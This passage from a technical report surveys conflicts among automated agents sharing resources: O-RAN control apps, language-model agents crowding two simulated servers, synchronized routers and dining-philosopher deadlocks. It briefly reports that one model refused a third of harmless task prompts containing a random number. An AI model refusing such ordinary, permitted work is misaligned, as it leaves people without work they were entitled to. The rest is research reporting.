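| Both agents with AURA | 1.4 | 0.4 | 92.9 | 0.3 |

AURA protected slice 2 and almost stopped the cap from moving. The evidence that the agents' interaction caused the trouble is much weaker.

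Natanzi and Tang write that the cap does not change when either agent runs alone, but they did not test the energy agent alone. The latency agent cannot change the cap, so its result was bound to be zero. An energy agent running alone would also change the cap as traffic rises and falls, because it is designed to do so. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the 8.4 blocks came from the conflict.

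In the second traffic cycle, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. Only one run reached the predicted minimum of four, so the results give limited support to the first proposition. If g was below 1, the proposition does not apply, and the results neither contradict nor confirm it.

The interaction also did not cause the harm to slice 2, which missed its throughput target more often with the latency agent alone (55.0 per cent) than with both agents (40.2 per cent). The latency agent kept enlarging slice 1's quota, and once the quotas exceeded the cap, scaling took blocks from slice 2. AURA's feasibility check would prevent this even with only one agent.

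The latency agent was unlikely to meet its target. Even without agents, the delay was too long in 82.8 per cent of measurements, which Natanzi and Tang attribute to noise in the simulated radio system. Raising the quota hardly changed that share, so the agent nearly always had a reason to request a larger one.

### Why the protected slice did worse

With AURA, slice 1 missed its delay target in 92.9 per cent of measurements, the worst result of the four arrangements, although its quota settled at about 25.5 blocks, compared with a fixed 22 in the runs without agents. Natanzi and Tang then ran the system without agents, with settings fixed close to those AURA had reached (quotas of 26 and 18 and a cap of 44), and slice 1 missed its target in 87.0 per cent of measurements. They suspect that frequent updates to the settings account for the difference of about six points, but five runs per arrangement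 were too few to be sure.

Those settings also explain why AURA rejected so many proposals. The quotas add up to exactly 44, so AURA has to reject any increase in a quota and any cut in the cap. Over the five runs it rejected 548 proposals, 537 because they were not feasible and 11 because they failed the waiting-time check. None failed the minimum-step check, because the agents always moved by two blocks. The experiment therefore tested the feasibility check thoroughly but barely tested the other two, even though the convergence argument depends on the waiting time.

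Giving slice 1 the highest priority did not end this standoff. Priority decides between proposals that arrive at about the same time, but it does not reverse an earlier cut to the cap that AURA has already admitted. Natanzi and Tang suggest letting an agent propose a larger quota and a larger cap as a single change.

### When agents can share a setting without priorities

Fixed priorities can also do harm when there is no real conflict. Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, study agents that act only when a measurement leaves an acceptable range. If two agents have targets r₁ and r₂ for the same measurement and tolerances δ₁ and δ₂, their ranges overlap if and only if

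|r₁ − r₂| ≤ δ₁ + δ₂.

For example, a throughput agent with a target of 35 Mbps and an energy agent with a target of 21 Mbps can share control if each tolerates a deviation of 10 Mbps, because both then accept anything from 25 to 31 Mbps. More than two agents can share control if the ranges of every pair overlap.

Zolghadr and colleagues simulated two such agents, both with fixed rules, that controlled the number of resource blocks in one cell. In a busy cell where the agents' ranges overlapped, throughput fell outside an agent's range by an average of about 0.2 per cent when the agents shared control. When the energy agent always had priority, the average was about 4 per cent, because the throughput agent could not correct its shortfall.

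Even when the two agents' ranges overlap, the cell cannot always deliver a throughput inside the overlap. The simulated base station could provide only 6, 15, 25, 50, 75 or 100 blocks. When the targets were 18 to 20 Mbps apart, the ranges still overlapped slightly, but none of these allocations produced a throughput inside the overlap, and the average deviation rose to about 5.8 per cent. Too little traffic can have the same effect, since a cell cannot deliver 37 Mbps if its users request only 30 Mbps.

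This test would not have detected the conflict in the AURA experiment. The test applies to agents that change the same setting, and it compares only measurements that both agents use. The AURA agents changed different settings, and one measured delay and throughput while the other measured utilisation. Zolghadr and colleagues leave indirect conflicts to later work.

When the agents conflict, someone still has to choose the order of priority. AURA puts energy last, but *Agentic Open RAN* (2026), which describes a control system with one rApp and three xApps, gives an example order that puts energy first. The same proposals could therefore have opposite outcomes on networks that use different orders.

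### Predicting conflicts before installation

An operator can also look for conflicts before installing an app. PACIFISTA, a system Brach del Prever and colleagues built, runs each app alone in a test network and records how often it chooses each setting and the resulting performance. It then compares two apps' records and calculates a severity score between 0 and 1, where 0 means they lead to the same performance. The operator sets a limit, and PACIFISTA admits apps in order of priority as long as their scores with those already admitted stay within the limit. In one test, the first app scored 0.21 with the second and 0.59 with the fifth, so an operator with a limit of 0.25 could run it with the second but not with the fifth.

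In another test, an energy-saving app and a throughput app made the number of blocks swing back and forth. Throughput fell to about half of what the throughput app achieved alone, and the cell used more blocks than it did with the energy app alone.

In the test by Brach del Prever and colleagues, each app drew a new random allocation around its own fixed average every quarter of a second, and the newest allocation replaced the previous one. The allocation swung because the two apps kept overriding each other. These swings are not evidence of a feedback loop like the one Natanzi and Tang describe, because the apps did not react to the state of the network.

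A follow-up by Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, uses the same records to predict how a network will perform when apps run together. The prediction gives each app a weight

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / (1/τ₁ + … + 1/τₙ),

where τᵢ is the time between that app's actions. If one app acts every two seconds and another every ten, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. Two apps that act equally often can make a setting oscillate, whereas an app that acts much more often than the other largely gets its way.

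Predicted throughput was close to measured throughput for an energy app and a throughput app that added or removed three blocks at a time. The method assumes that each app behaves much as it did alone, and its designers warn that it may be less accurate when apps react strongly to each other. In the AURA experiment, slice 1's quota moved by 19.0 blocks when the latency agent ran alone and by 10.4 when the energy agent ran too, so a record of the latency agent running alone would have been a misleading guide to what happened when both ran.

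Conflicts are harder to predict when apps use machine learning. *ZODIAC* (2026) notes that engineers cannot tell from a neural network's logic when it will conflict with another app. If an app continues to learn after installation, its earlier test results could also become out of date.

### Tests with learned agents

Natanzi and Tang plan to repeat their experiment with learned agents. Other researchers have tested learned apps on mobile networks but measured different things.

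PACIFISTA's tests included three apps trained by reinforcement learning. All three had the same goals, and their scores, which Brach del Prever and colleagues calculated from separate records, showed little conflict. The test that showed swings used only the random apps.

Agents that share a goal can still reduce a network's performance. In *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025) trained two apps to send as much data as possible through a simulated network. One set the transmission power for each group of resource blocks, and the other chose which phone received each group. Running both without coordination reduced performance by 5 per cent with light traffic and slow-moving users, and by 16 per cent with heavy traffic and fast-moving users.

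Each app had trained in a network that divided the other app's resource equally. When both ran, the first could spend power on blocks that the second had not assigned to any phone, or the second could give a phone many blocks that received little power. Cinemre and colleagues then trained a scheduler to decide which app should run. This improved performance, but running one app alone still worked better. Performance was best when the scheduler could also replace either app with a rule that divided that app's resource equally. The researchers measured a loss of performance but did not report whether the settings oscillated.

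Xia and colleagues tested language models. In their system, xTRUCE, an app requests a target, such as a data rate or an energy limit, and a central program calculates the base station's settings. It enforces physical limits and guaranteed data rates, satisfies the remaining targets in the operator's order of priority, and limits how far power and capacity shares can change in one round. That last limit works like the ARPANET's cap on changes in a link's routing metric.

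Xia and colleagues tested xTRUCE in simulations with rule-based apps and deliberately corrupted requests. It never broke a physical limit or a guaranteed rate. A simpler method that only trimmed actions to fit the physical limits left at least one protected user below the guaranteed rate in 65 to 92 per cent of rounds.

They then connected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to an app responsible for data rates and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to one responsible for energy, and started each with an unachievable target. After every round, xTRUCE reported which targets it had relaxed, by how much, and which limits had prevented them from being met. The table shows how often the models' targets remained unmet over 16 rounds.

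| Feedback to the model | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 24% | 29% |
| Only whether the network met the target | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

With full reports, the GPT model found an achievable target after one round and Claude within three. At one point Claude set its energy limit to exactly the amount used in the previous round, so ordinary fluctuation pushed consumption slightly above it.

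This is direct evidence that language models can adjust their requests when an admission rule gives them enough detail. It is only weak evidence about stability, because Xia and colleagues measured unmet targets and broken limits, not oscillation. Their tests with real radio signals used rule-based apps. xTRUCE also leaves out conflicts between rApps, the slower kind of app that Natanzi and Tang studied.

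Researchers have studied cooperation between agents more than rivalry. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN research, describes language-model systems in which several agents divide the work within a single control loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) reports that apps trained together to cooperate perform much better than apps trained independently. But joint training is difficult to arrange when competing companies supply the apps.

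### Keeping accepted decisions valid

*Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) explains that formal guarantees of stability are hard to obtain in these networks because controllers act at different speeds, observe only part of the system, face random changes in radio conditions, and may adapt to each other. In place of such guarantees, the paper recommends measures such as limits on the rate and size of changes, protection against rapid reversals, and priorities. AURA combines several of these measures.

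Belter and Głąbowski find no general method for ensuring that control loops remain compatible when they depend on the same changing network. Existing O-RAN systems mostly either block actions using fixed rules or reverse them after performance has suffered. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each accepted decision and rechecking the decision when those assumptions no longer hold.

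In the AURA experiment, such a system could have recorded that lowering the cap was acceptable because slice 1 had little traffic. It would then have reconsidered the cut when traffic rose, whereas AURA kept the lower cap until the energy agent proposed raising it. Belter and Głąbowski outline an architecture and a formal model for this approach but have not yet tested it in an experiment.

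## Language-model agents choosing between shared servers

The two agents in the AURA experiment followed fixed rules and had conflicting aims. Language-model agents can interfere with one another even when their aims are compatible. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents, all running the same model, one job to run on either of two shared simulated servers. They instructed each agent to finish its own job before a deadline and set no goal for the group.

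In every round, each agent requests server A, requests server B or waits. When both servers work normally, A can complete six jobs a round and B two. If a server receives too many requests, a lottery decides which ones it accepts, and the rejected agents can try again in the next round. Jobs unfinished after four rounds expire. All the agents read the same status report, which shows each server's capacity two rounds earlier. They cannot communicate or see one another's current choices. In some runs, they also learn how many requests each server received, completed and rejected in the previous round.

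### A swing between two working servers

Ezaki and colleagues first ran the system without any failure, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. When the agents could see the request counts, all 12 groups behaved identically.

| Round | Requests to A | Requests to B | Jobs completed | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

After the first round, the counts showed many agents at A and none at B, so all ten rejected agents switched to B. This was the same mistake the four cars made when they all changed roads at once. The last two jobs finished in the fourth round.

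When the counts were hidden, most rejected agents tried A again, and jobs waited an average of 0.83 rounds instead of 1.25. The best possible split, with A accepting six requests and B two in each round, would have taken two rounds, with an average wait of 0.5 rounds.

However, hiding the counts does not always help, because they can contain useful information. In another test, server A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered, but the status report still listed its capacity as zero. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74 per cent of their deadlines with the counts hidden and 20 per cent with them shown. When one agent succeeded at A, the others could see from the counts that the server was working again.

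An agent still had to try A first. To study this step alone, Ezaki and colleagues had ordinary code send every unfinished job to B for two rounds, then let the remaining 12 agents choose. The basic instructions already said that the report was old and that capacities could change, but in 1,152 decisions no agent running Luna or Haiku tried A. The researchers then added 69 words saying that A might recover once and would then keep working. With an expanded status report, 58 per cent of Luna agents and 99 per cent of Haiku agents now tried A.

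Haiku's agents responded more reliably to the new information than Luna's, but their groups completed fewer jobs. Almost all of Haiku's agents went to server A and left server B idle, so their groups completed an average of 6.1 of eight possible jobs. Luna's less consistent agents used both servers and completed an average of 7.5.

### Nine agents and eight places

The main test of crowding isolates a single decision. The first three rounds are run by code, and nine agents play the one that remains. Server A can complete six jobs and server B two, so at least one job must fail. The agents see a record showing that A served a request in the previous round and a description of how A can recover, so they can work out that A is available.

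If m agents request A and b request B, the number of completed jobs is

C = min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

Eight jobs finish if seven agents request A and two request B, or if six request A and three request B. If all nine request A, only six jobs finish. This is not an equilibrium, because each agent has a 67 per cent chance of success at A, but if one agent alone moved to B, it would be certain to succeed. A split of seven and two is an equilibrium, but nine identical agents that choose at the same time have no way to decide which two should go to B.

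The agents could each choose at random, independently requesting A with the same probability p and B otherwise. The number of requests to A then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in nine tosses of a biased coin. The expected number of completed jobs is the average number completed across all possible splits, weighted by the probability of each split. It is highest when p is about 0.741.

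| Requests to A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 or fewer |
| Probability (%) | 6.7 | 21.2 | 29.6 | 24.2 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 1.2 |

The weighted average is 7.40 jobs, the most that identical agents can expect when they choose independently, because even the best odds produce a poor split almost half the time. Agents that knew the capacities and cared only about their own jobs would reach an equilibrium at slightly different odds, each requesting A with probability 0.81 and together completing 7.29 jobs on average.

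### Results for five models

Ezaki and colleagues ran this test with five models and 24 groups per condition. The table gives the average number of jobs completed when they withheld the record of A's success, when they shared it, and when they also gave each agent a private random number between 0 and 1.

| Model | Record withheld | Record shared | Record and private number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
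| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

When the record was shared, none of the models reached 7.40. With four of the models, almost every agent chose server A. Gemini's agents used both servers but preferred the smaller one, and the researchers could not explain why.

Sharing the record helped Sol's agents complete many more jobs, because without it almost all of them stayed at B. It made little difference for Luna and Haiku. Without the record, their agents were uncertain and about half chose A, which spread the requests well enough to complete about as many jobs as with the correct information.

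### Crowding without copying

All nine agents chose before any of them could learn what the others had done, so they could not copy one another, as people often do when they crowd together. They had the same model and read the same text, so each had the same probability of choosing A. If that probability is close to 100 per cent, they all choose A without influencing one another.

The researchers checked this explanation against 72 versions of the final-round decision. For each version, they estimated how often agents chose each option in 11 groups, then predicted the result of the twelfth group, assuming its agents chose independently. In the 34 versions where choices varied, the average prediction differed from the average result by only 0.056 jobs. The choice probabilities therefore explain the average loss, but the test does not prove that the choices were independent in every respect.

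Giving agents identical inputs does little harm if the model's answers happen to vary by the right amount. With a compact status report, 74 per cent of Luna's agents chose A, almost exactly the ideal proportion, and they completed 7.33 jobs. An operator could not rely on this split, because when the researchers repeated the condition with new responses, 55 per cent chose A in one run and 71 per cent in another.

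Telling the agents how many competitors they had did not solve the problem either. Haiku's agents all chose A whether or not they were told that nine jobs remained. For Luna's agents, this information increased crowding with the compact report and reduced it with the expanded one.

Warning agents directly that others might follow the same advice can also fail. In an earlier study by the same group, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given this warning repeatedly chose between routes. Each agent tried to anticipate the others, but they all reasoned from the same message and again made similar choices, so the congestion continued.

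### Breaking the tie with private numbers

The private numbers in the table came with no instructions, yet they raised Sol's average from 6.00 jobs to 7.38 and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. They might have helped because the agents had different inputs, or because any number in the prompt changed the model's answers. To distinguish these explanations, Ezaki and colleagues distributed the same 24 numbers in two ways, showing each number to nine agents. In one arrangement, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other they received nine different ones. The two arrangements used the same set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were distributed among the groups.

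| Model | No number | Same number within a group | Different numbers within a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Overall, Sol's agents chose A about equally often in both arrangements, in 160 of 216 decisions with common numbers and 158 with different ones. But the groups with different numbers completed two more jobs on average, a difference that counting individual choices would not have revealed.

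Sol's agents seem to have used the number to randomize their choices. In a separate test, none of them chose B when their number was below 0.7, but two-thirds did when it was higher. Agents with different numbers therefore split between the two servers, while agents that shared a number mostly chose the same one. Seventeen of the 24 groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to B and completed only two to four jobs.

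This method uses random numbers to break symmetry, and whether it works depends on the model. The numbers had no effect on Haiku's choices and almost none on Luna's. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a random number, and each refusal was counted as waiting.

An explicit rule worked more widely. Under it, agents with a number below 0.22 were to request B and everyone else was to request A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. The average fell short of eight because the number of agents with numbers below 0.22 varied from group to group.

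A rule that sent low-numbered agents to B and left the others free to choose was less dependable. It helped Haiku, but in the first test more than half of Luna's free agents also went to B, and Luna's completions fell from 6.25 to 5.25. In a later test that also showed agents the number of competitors, the same rule raised Luna's completions from 7.12 to 7.67.

Completing eight jobs every time requires assigning the places, for example by a fixed order. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that sees all the waiting jobs and tracks the remaining capacity as it assigns them. They propose testing it against a simple scheduling program with the same information, since the task may not need a language model.

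### When crowding costs nothing

Nine agents at one server waste capacity only if that server cannot finish their jobs in time. Suppose n jobs remain, the servers can complete a and b jobs a round, and h rounds are left. If every agent keeps choosing A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha).

The first term is the number of jobs both servers together could finish before the deadline, and the second is the number A could finish alone. With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round left, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With two rounds left, A can finish all nine jobs and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if only six jobs remain. Haiku's agents chose A in all of these cases, and their losses matched the formula exactly.

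Crowding therefore does the most harm when capacity is short and deadlines are close. In the run without a failure, the agents swung from server A to server B and back, but they still finished every job within four rounds, though later than necessary. A monitor that compares the demand sent to a server with what the server can finish in time would be more useful than one that raises an alarm whenever agents act alike, because many such cases are harmless.

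Sharing correct information can even reduce the work completed. When server A recovered to a capacity of only three, the record of its success raised the proportion of Luna's agents choosing it from 36 to 91 per cent, and the number of jobs completed fell from 4.71 to 3.75.

These experiments tested language-model agents directly, but in a narrow setting. There were only two servers, both simulated, and each episode lasted at most five rounds. Each decision started from a fresh prompt that included the agent's recent requests and their outcomes, and nothing carried over between episodes. The experiments therefore cannot show whether agents that remember earlier episodes would settle into a good division of work or keep oscillating, as the mathematical learners on two links did. Each group also used a single model, whereas agents sharing real infrastructure may run different models.

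### Routers that fell into step

Network engineers had met a similar problem decades earlier, when machines acted at the same time without any reason to. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) describes a local network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in 1988, where each router sent a routing message every 120 seconds. The engineers restarted the routers after a failure, and within hours all of them were sending their messages at the same moment.

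The routers synchronized because each one set the timer for its next message only after preparing and sending the current one and processing any message that arrived while it was busy. Two routers whose messages overlapped therefore finished and set their timers at the same time, so they stayed synchronized.

Once a cluster formed, it tended to grow. In Floyd and Jacobson's simulations, a router took 0.11 seconds to handle each message. A lone router therefore set its timer after 0.11 seconds, while routers in a cluster of five handled all five messages first, which took 0.55 seconds. The cluster fell another 0.44 seconds behind the lone routers in every round, until its messages overlapped with those of a router due slightly later, which then joined it.

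Small random variations in timing can break up a cluster, so the result depends on whether the clustering or the randomness is stronger. Floyd and Jacobson found that the change from evenly spread to synchronised messages is abrupt. In their model, when timers varied by up to 0.11 seconds either way, the routers synchronised once there were about nine of them. With variations of up to 0.3 seconds, the threshold was about 22. Adding one router could therefore make evenly spread messages all arrive together, just as adding a fourth agent made the two servers unstable. The simplified model explains why the threshold is sharp but does not predict exactly where it lies in a real network.

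Floyd and Jacobson's remedy was to draw each waiting time at random from between half and one and a half times the normal period, so a two-minute timer would run for one to three minutes. This is more variation than most cases need, but a very small amount may not be enough. Routers at one company took about 0.3 seconds to process a message, and Floyd and Jacobson calculated that these routers needed at least a second of random variation.

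Another solution is to let the timer run independently of the router's other work. This keeps the timers from creating clusters, but it does not separate routers that already act together, for example after a power failure restarts them all at once. Agents that an operator starts on the same schedule would have the same problem.

Floyd and Jacobson found that paths to MIT lost data every 90 seconds because some routers stopped forwarding traffic while they processed large routing updates. It remained unclear whether those updates were synchronised, and Floyd and Jacobson had no direct evidence that synchronised routing messages had disrupted the internet.

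The routers synchronized by affecting one another's timers, but the language-model agents needed no contact to make the same choice. Random timers make agents act at different times but do not directly vary their choices, as private numbers do. In the final-round test, random timing would not have helped if every agent had still chosen A before the deadline. With more rounds, it could let later agents see what earlier ones had chosen.

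### The format of the status report

In the two-server experiments, the layout of the status report strongly affected agents' choices. Among Haiku's agents given the description of A's possible recovery, 1 per cent tried A after reading the compact report, compared with 99 per cent after reading the expanded one. Both reports contained the same capacities and observation times. In a follow-up test, printing the time beside each server, with matching wording in the instructions, increased the share of agents that tried A by 71 percentage points for Haiku and 92 for Luna.

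In an August 2026 study, *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, the same researchers, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, show that such choices can also change how a group behaves over time. They placed 17 simulated agents on a circle. At each step, an agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to move forward, stay or move back. Each agent also drifted at its own slow speed. The agents had no goal, and nobody asked them to gather.

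The researchers described the agents' positions in three ways. One used six numbers to summarize the broad pattern. The other two were histograms that gave the fraction of agents in each of 24 sections of the circle. One histogram labelled each section by its centre and the other by its boundaries. The table shows how many of six runs ended with the agents closely aligned after 100 steps.

| Model and distance moved per action | Six-number summary | Histogram with centres | Histogram with boundaries |
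|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, short | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, long | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, short | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, long | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The format that synchronised agents running one model kept agents running the other from synchronising, so no format was safe for both. The summary also left out some of the detail in the histograms, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

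Ezaki and colleagues held 48 situations fixed and described each one in different ways. For GPT-5.4 mini, changing only the labels on the histogram shifted an average of 29 per cent of the probability from one action to another, compared with 9 per cent when they repeated the same description. Adding irrelevant text to the six-number summary shifted 41 per cent. The researchers measured single answers and did not test whether a change of presentation alone can make a whole group synchronise.

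The study provides no direct evidence about servers, since its agents had nothing to gain or lose. But it does suggest that operators should treat the format of a shared report as part of the control system. A new dashboard layout could change how strongly all the agents react, even if the figures and the models stay the same, so engineers would have to measure the group's gain again after changing the layout.

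### Do more capable models crowd more?

In February 2026, Mori and Johnson reported in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that more capable models overloaded a shared supply more often than less capable ones. They used a version of the *El Farol* problem, named after a bar that people enjoy only when it is not too crowded. In every round, each agent decides whether to request one unit of a limited supply. It scores a point if it requests a unit and the supply is sufficient, or if it holds back and the supply is overloaded. Otherwise it loses a point. The agents know the capacity, the number of players and recent demand.

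With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5 per cent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 per cent. Agents that each decided by coin flip would overload it in 31.25 per cent of rounds, because five of the 16 possible results of four flips have at least three heads.

The larger models were GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the smaller ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Mori and Johnson also acknowledge that their 43 runs varied several other things along with model size, including the personalities they assigned to the agents. They give no margins of error for the comparison.

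The agents' personality affected how often they overloaded the supply more than model size did. In groups of three large-model agents sharing a supply with a capacity of one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25 per cent of rounds and optimistic agents in 89 per cent. Overload may therefore depend more on the agents' instructions than on the model's intelligence.

Coin flipping is also a demanding standard, because the scoring rewards requests. If four agents choose independently and care only about their own points, then at the equilibrium where all use the same odds, each requests a unit with a probability of about 65 per cent, and they overload the supply in about 57 per cent of rounds. The smaller models came close to that overload rate, and only the larger ones did clearly worse.

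A follow-up paper, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), reports that the result depends on scarcity. Its seven agents used very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Groups that combined different models with learning caused more overload than the simplest group when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents, but almost no overload when there was room for more than half.

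Johnson concludes that identical, cheap software is best when capacity is scarce. But the simplest group in the experiment consisted of independent coin flips, with odds set to match the capacity. Its success suggests that well-chosen random odds help, but it doesn't show that identical language models would do well. The language models in the experiment only predicted the next number in a list of past demand, and separate code turned each prediction into a decision.

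The two-server experiments do not support a simple link between capability and crowding. Sol and Opus used more reasoning than Luna and Haiku, but nearly every agent chose server A with all four models. However, Sol made good use of private numbers that Haiku ignored.

Language-model agents can settle into an equilibrium when they can adjust their demand gradually. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents running Gemini Pro repeatedly decided how much of a resource to request, and each received a share in proportion to its request. They eventually converged to the equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. They could correct a mistake by asking for slightly more or less, whereas an agent with one job and two servers has to move all of its demand at once.

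## Deadlock among agents that need the same resources

The agents choosing between two servers needed only one place each, so a rejected agent held nothing that the others needed. Agents that need several resources at once can block each other. Suppose one agent locks a database and then waits for a configuration file, while another locks the file and then waits for the database. Both wait forever, although the system has everything that either of them needs.

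### Four conditions

The standard analysis dates from 1971, when Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, listed four conditions that together produce a deadlock:

- Only one agent can use a resource at a time.
- Agents keep what they already hold while they wait for more.
- Nobody can take a resource away from an agent before it has finished.
- The waiting forms a circle, in which each agent holds something that the next one needs.

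Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock. Exclusive use is often unavoidable, for example when agents edit the same file. Coffman and colleagues describe a way to remove each of the others. An agent can request everything it needs at the start, but some resources may then sit idle for a long time. An agent whose request fails can release what it holds and start again, which is practical only if it can save its work. All agents can also acquire resources in the same fixed order, which prevents a circle of agents waiting on each other.

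The usual illustration is the *dining philosophers*, a puzzle based on an exam question that Edsger Dijkstra set in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, every fork is in use and nobody can eat.

If the forks are numbered from 1 to 5 and every philosopher takes the lower-numbered adjacent fork first, four philosophers still begin on the same side as before, but the one between forks 5 and 1 has to begin with fork 1. That leaves fork 5 on the table, so the philosopher holding fork 4 can take it and eat.

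The same argument works for any number of agents and resources. If agents request only resources with higher numbers than those they hold, a circle of k waiting agents would require

r₁ < r₂ < … < rₖ < r₁,

where r₁ to rₖ are the numbers of the resources they hold. No set of numbers can satisfy this.

The order prevents deadlock but does not guarantee everyone a turn, because a slow philosopher can keep losing a fork to a faster neighbour. It also works best when agents know in advance what they will need. An agent that holds resources 3 and 5 and then discovers that it needs 2 has to release both and start again.

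### Switches that paused one another

*RDMA over Commodity Ethernet at Scale* (Guo et al., 2016) describes a deadlock in a Microsoft test cluster. The cluster's network was designed not to lose packets through overload. When a switch's buffer filled past a set level, the switch sent a pause signal to the neighbour supplying the packets, which stopped sending until there was room. The switches were agents with fixed rules, and they shared buffer space. Each packet kept its place in one buffer while it waited for a place in the next.

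Microsoft's engineers had believed this network could not deadlock. Packets went up from the switch in the sender's rack to a higher-level switch, then down to the receiver's rack, and never back up. They therefore used buffers in a fixed order, always those on the way up before those on the way down.

Failed servers broke the order. Each rack switch stored a server's hardware address for four hours, but stored the port that led to that address for only five minutes. Soon after a server failed, the switch therefore had an address without a port. By default, it then sent copies of any packet for that server out of all its other ports, including those that led back up.

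In a simplified example, two higher-level switches, A and B, connect racks 1 and 2. Packets for a dead server in rack 2 reached that rack's switch through A, and copies joined its queue for B. As other traffic backed up, rack 2's switch paused A, and A paused rack 1's switch. Packets for a dead server in rack 1 then reached that rack's switch through B, and copies joined its queue for A, which was already paused. Rack 1's switch therefore paused B, and B paused rack 2's switch. All four switches were waiting for one another in a circle. Restarting the servers did not help, because the packets were stuck in the switches.

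The engineers restored the order by making the switch drop a packet when it did not know the packet's port, instead of copying it. However, *Datacenter Ethernet and RDMA* (2023) warns that the temporary conditions after a link fails can cause deadlock even if the network's normal routes are free of it.

Operators therefore also use a watchdog, a program that detects pauses that last too long. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the watchdog breaks a deadlock by discarding packets after a pause of more than 200 milliseconds. This forced release is acceptable because the sender can resend the packets.

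A single faulty part can have a similar effect without a circular wait. In Microsoft's live network, broken network cards sometimes sent pause signals continuously, and the pauses spread from switch to switch. Such "storms" may now be rare. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026), NVIDIA's account of its own equipment, reports none in more than two years on the largest AI clusters, although the company still installs a watchdog for them.

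### Language models at the philosophers' table

In February 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested language-model agents on the dining philosophers problem in *DPBench*, a study they later revised and extended. All the philosophers in a group ran the same model. Each agent could observe only its own two forks. At each step, it could take the left one, take the right one, release what it held, or wait. The prompt asked the agents to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group, and share them fairly.

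The table shows the results for five philosophers who could not communicate. Each figure comes from 20 or 30 runs, and the range is a 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Player | Deadlock when all act at once (%) | Range (%) | Deadlock when taking turns (%) | Meals per step when all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25 | 11–47 | 0 | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55 | 34–74 | 60 | 0.455 |
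| Grok 4.1 | 70 | 48–86 | 25 | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7 | 59–88 | 0 | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | 74–97 | 0 | 0.146 |
| Random choices | 13.3 | 5–30 | 0 | 0.303 |

When all the agents acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. The agents probably deadlocked because identical agents tend to make the same choice, as when nine of them went to the same server. Here, if all the agents make the same first choice, they use up all the forks.

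In one run, three GPT-5.2 agents came close to the textbook solution of taking the forks in a fixed order. Each said it was following a consistent order and took its right fork. But "right fork first" is not a fixed order of the forks, because one philosopher's right fork is a neighbour's left fork. A fixed order requires at least one philosopher to take the left fork first. The prompt did not number the forks, which made such an order harder to find.

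Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock (%) | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.146 |
| One round of messages | 86.7 | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0 | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5 | 0.532 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85 | 0.146 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5 | 0.585 |
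| Prompt to wait a turn or two at times | 0 | 0.275 |
| Prompt with an odd-even rule | 0 | 0.733 |

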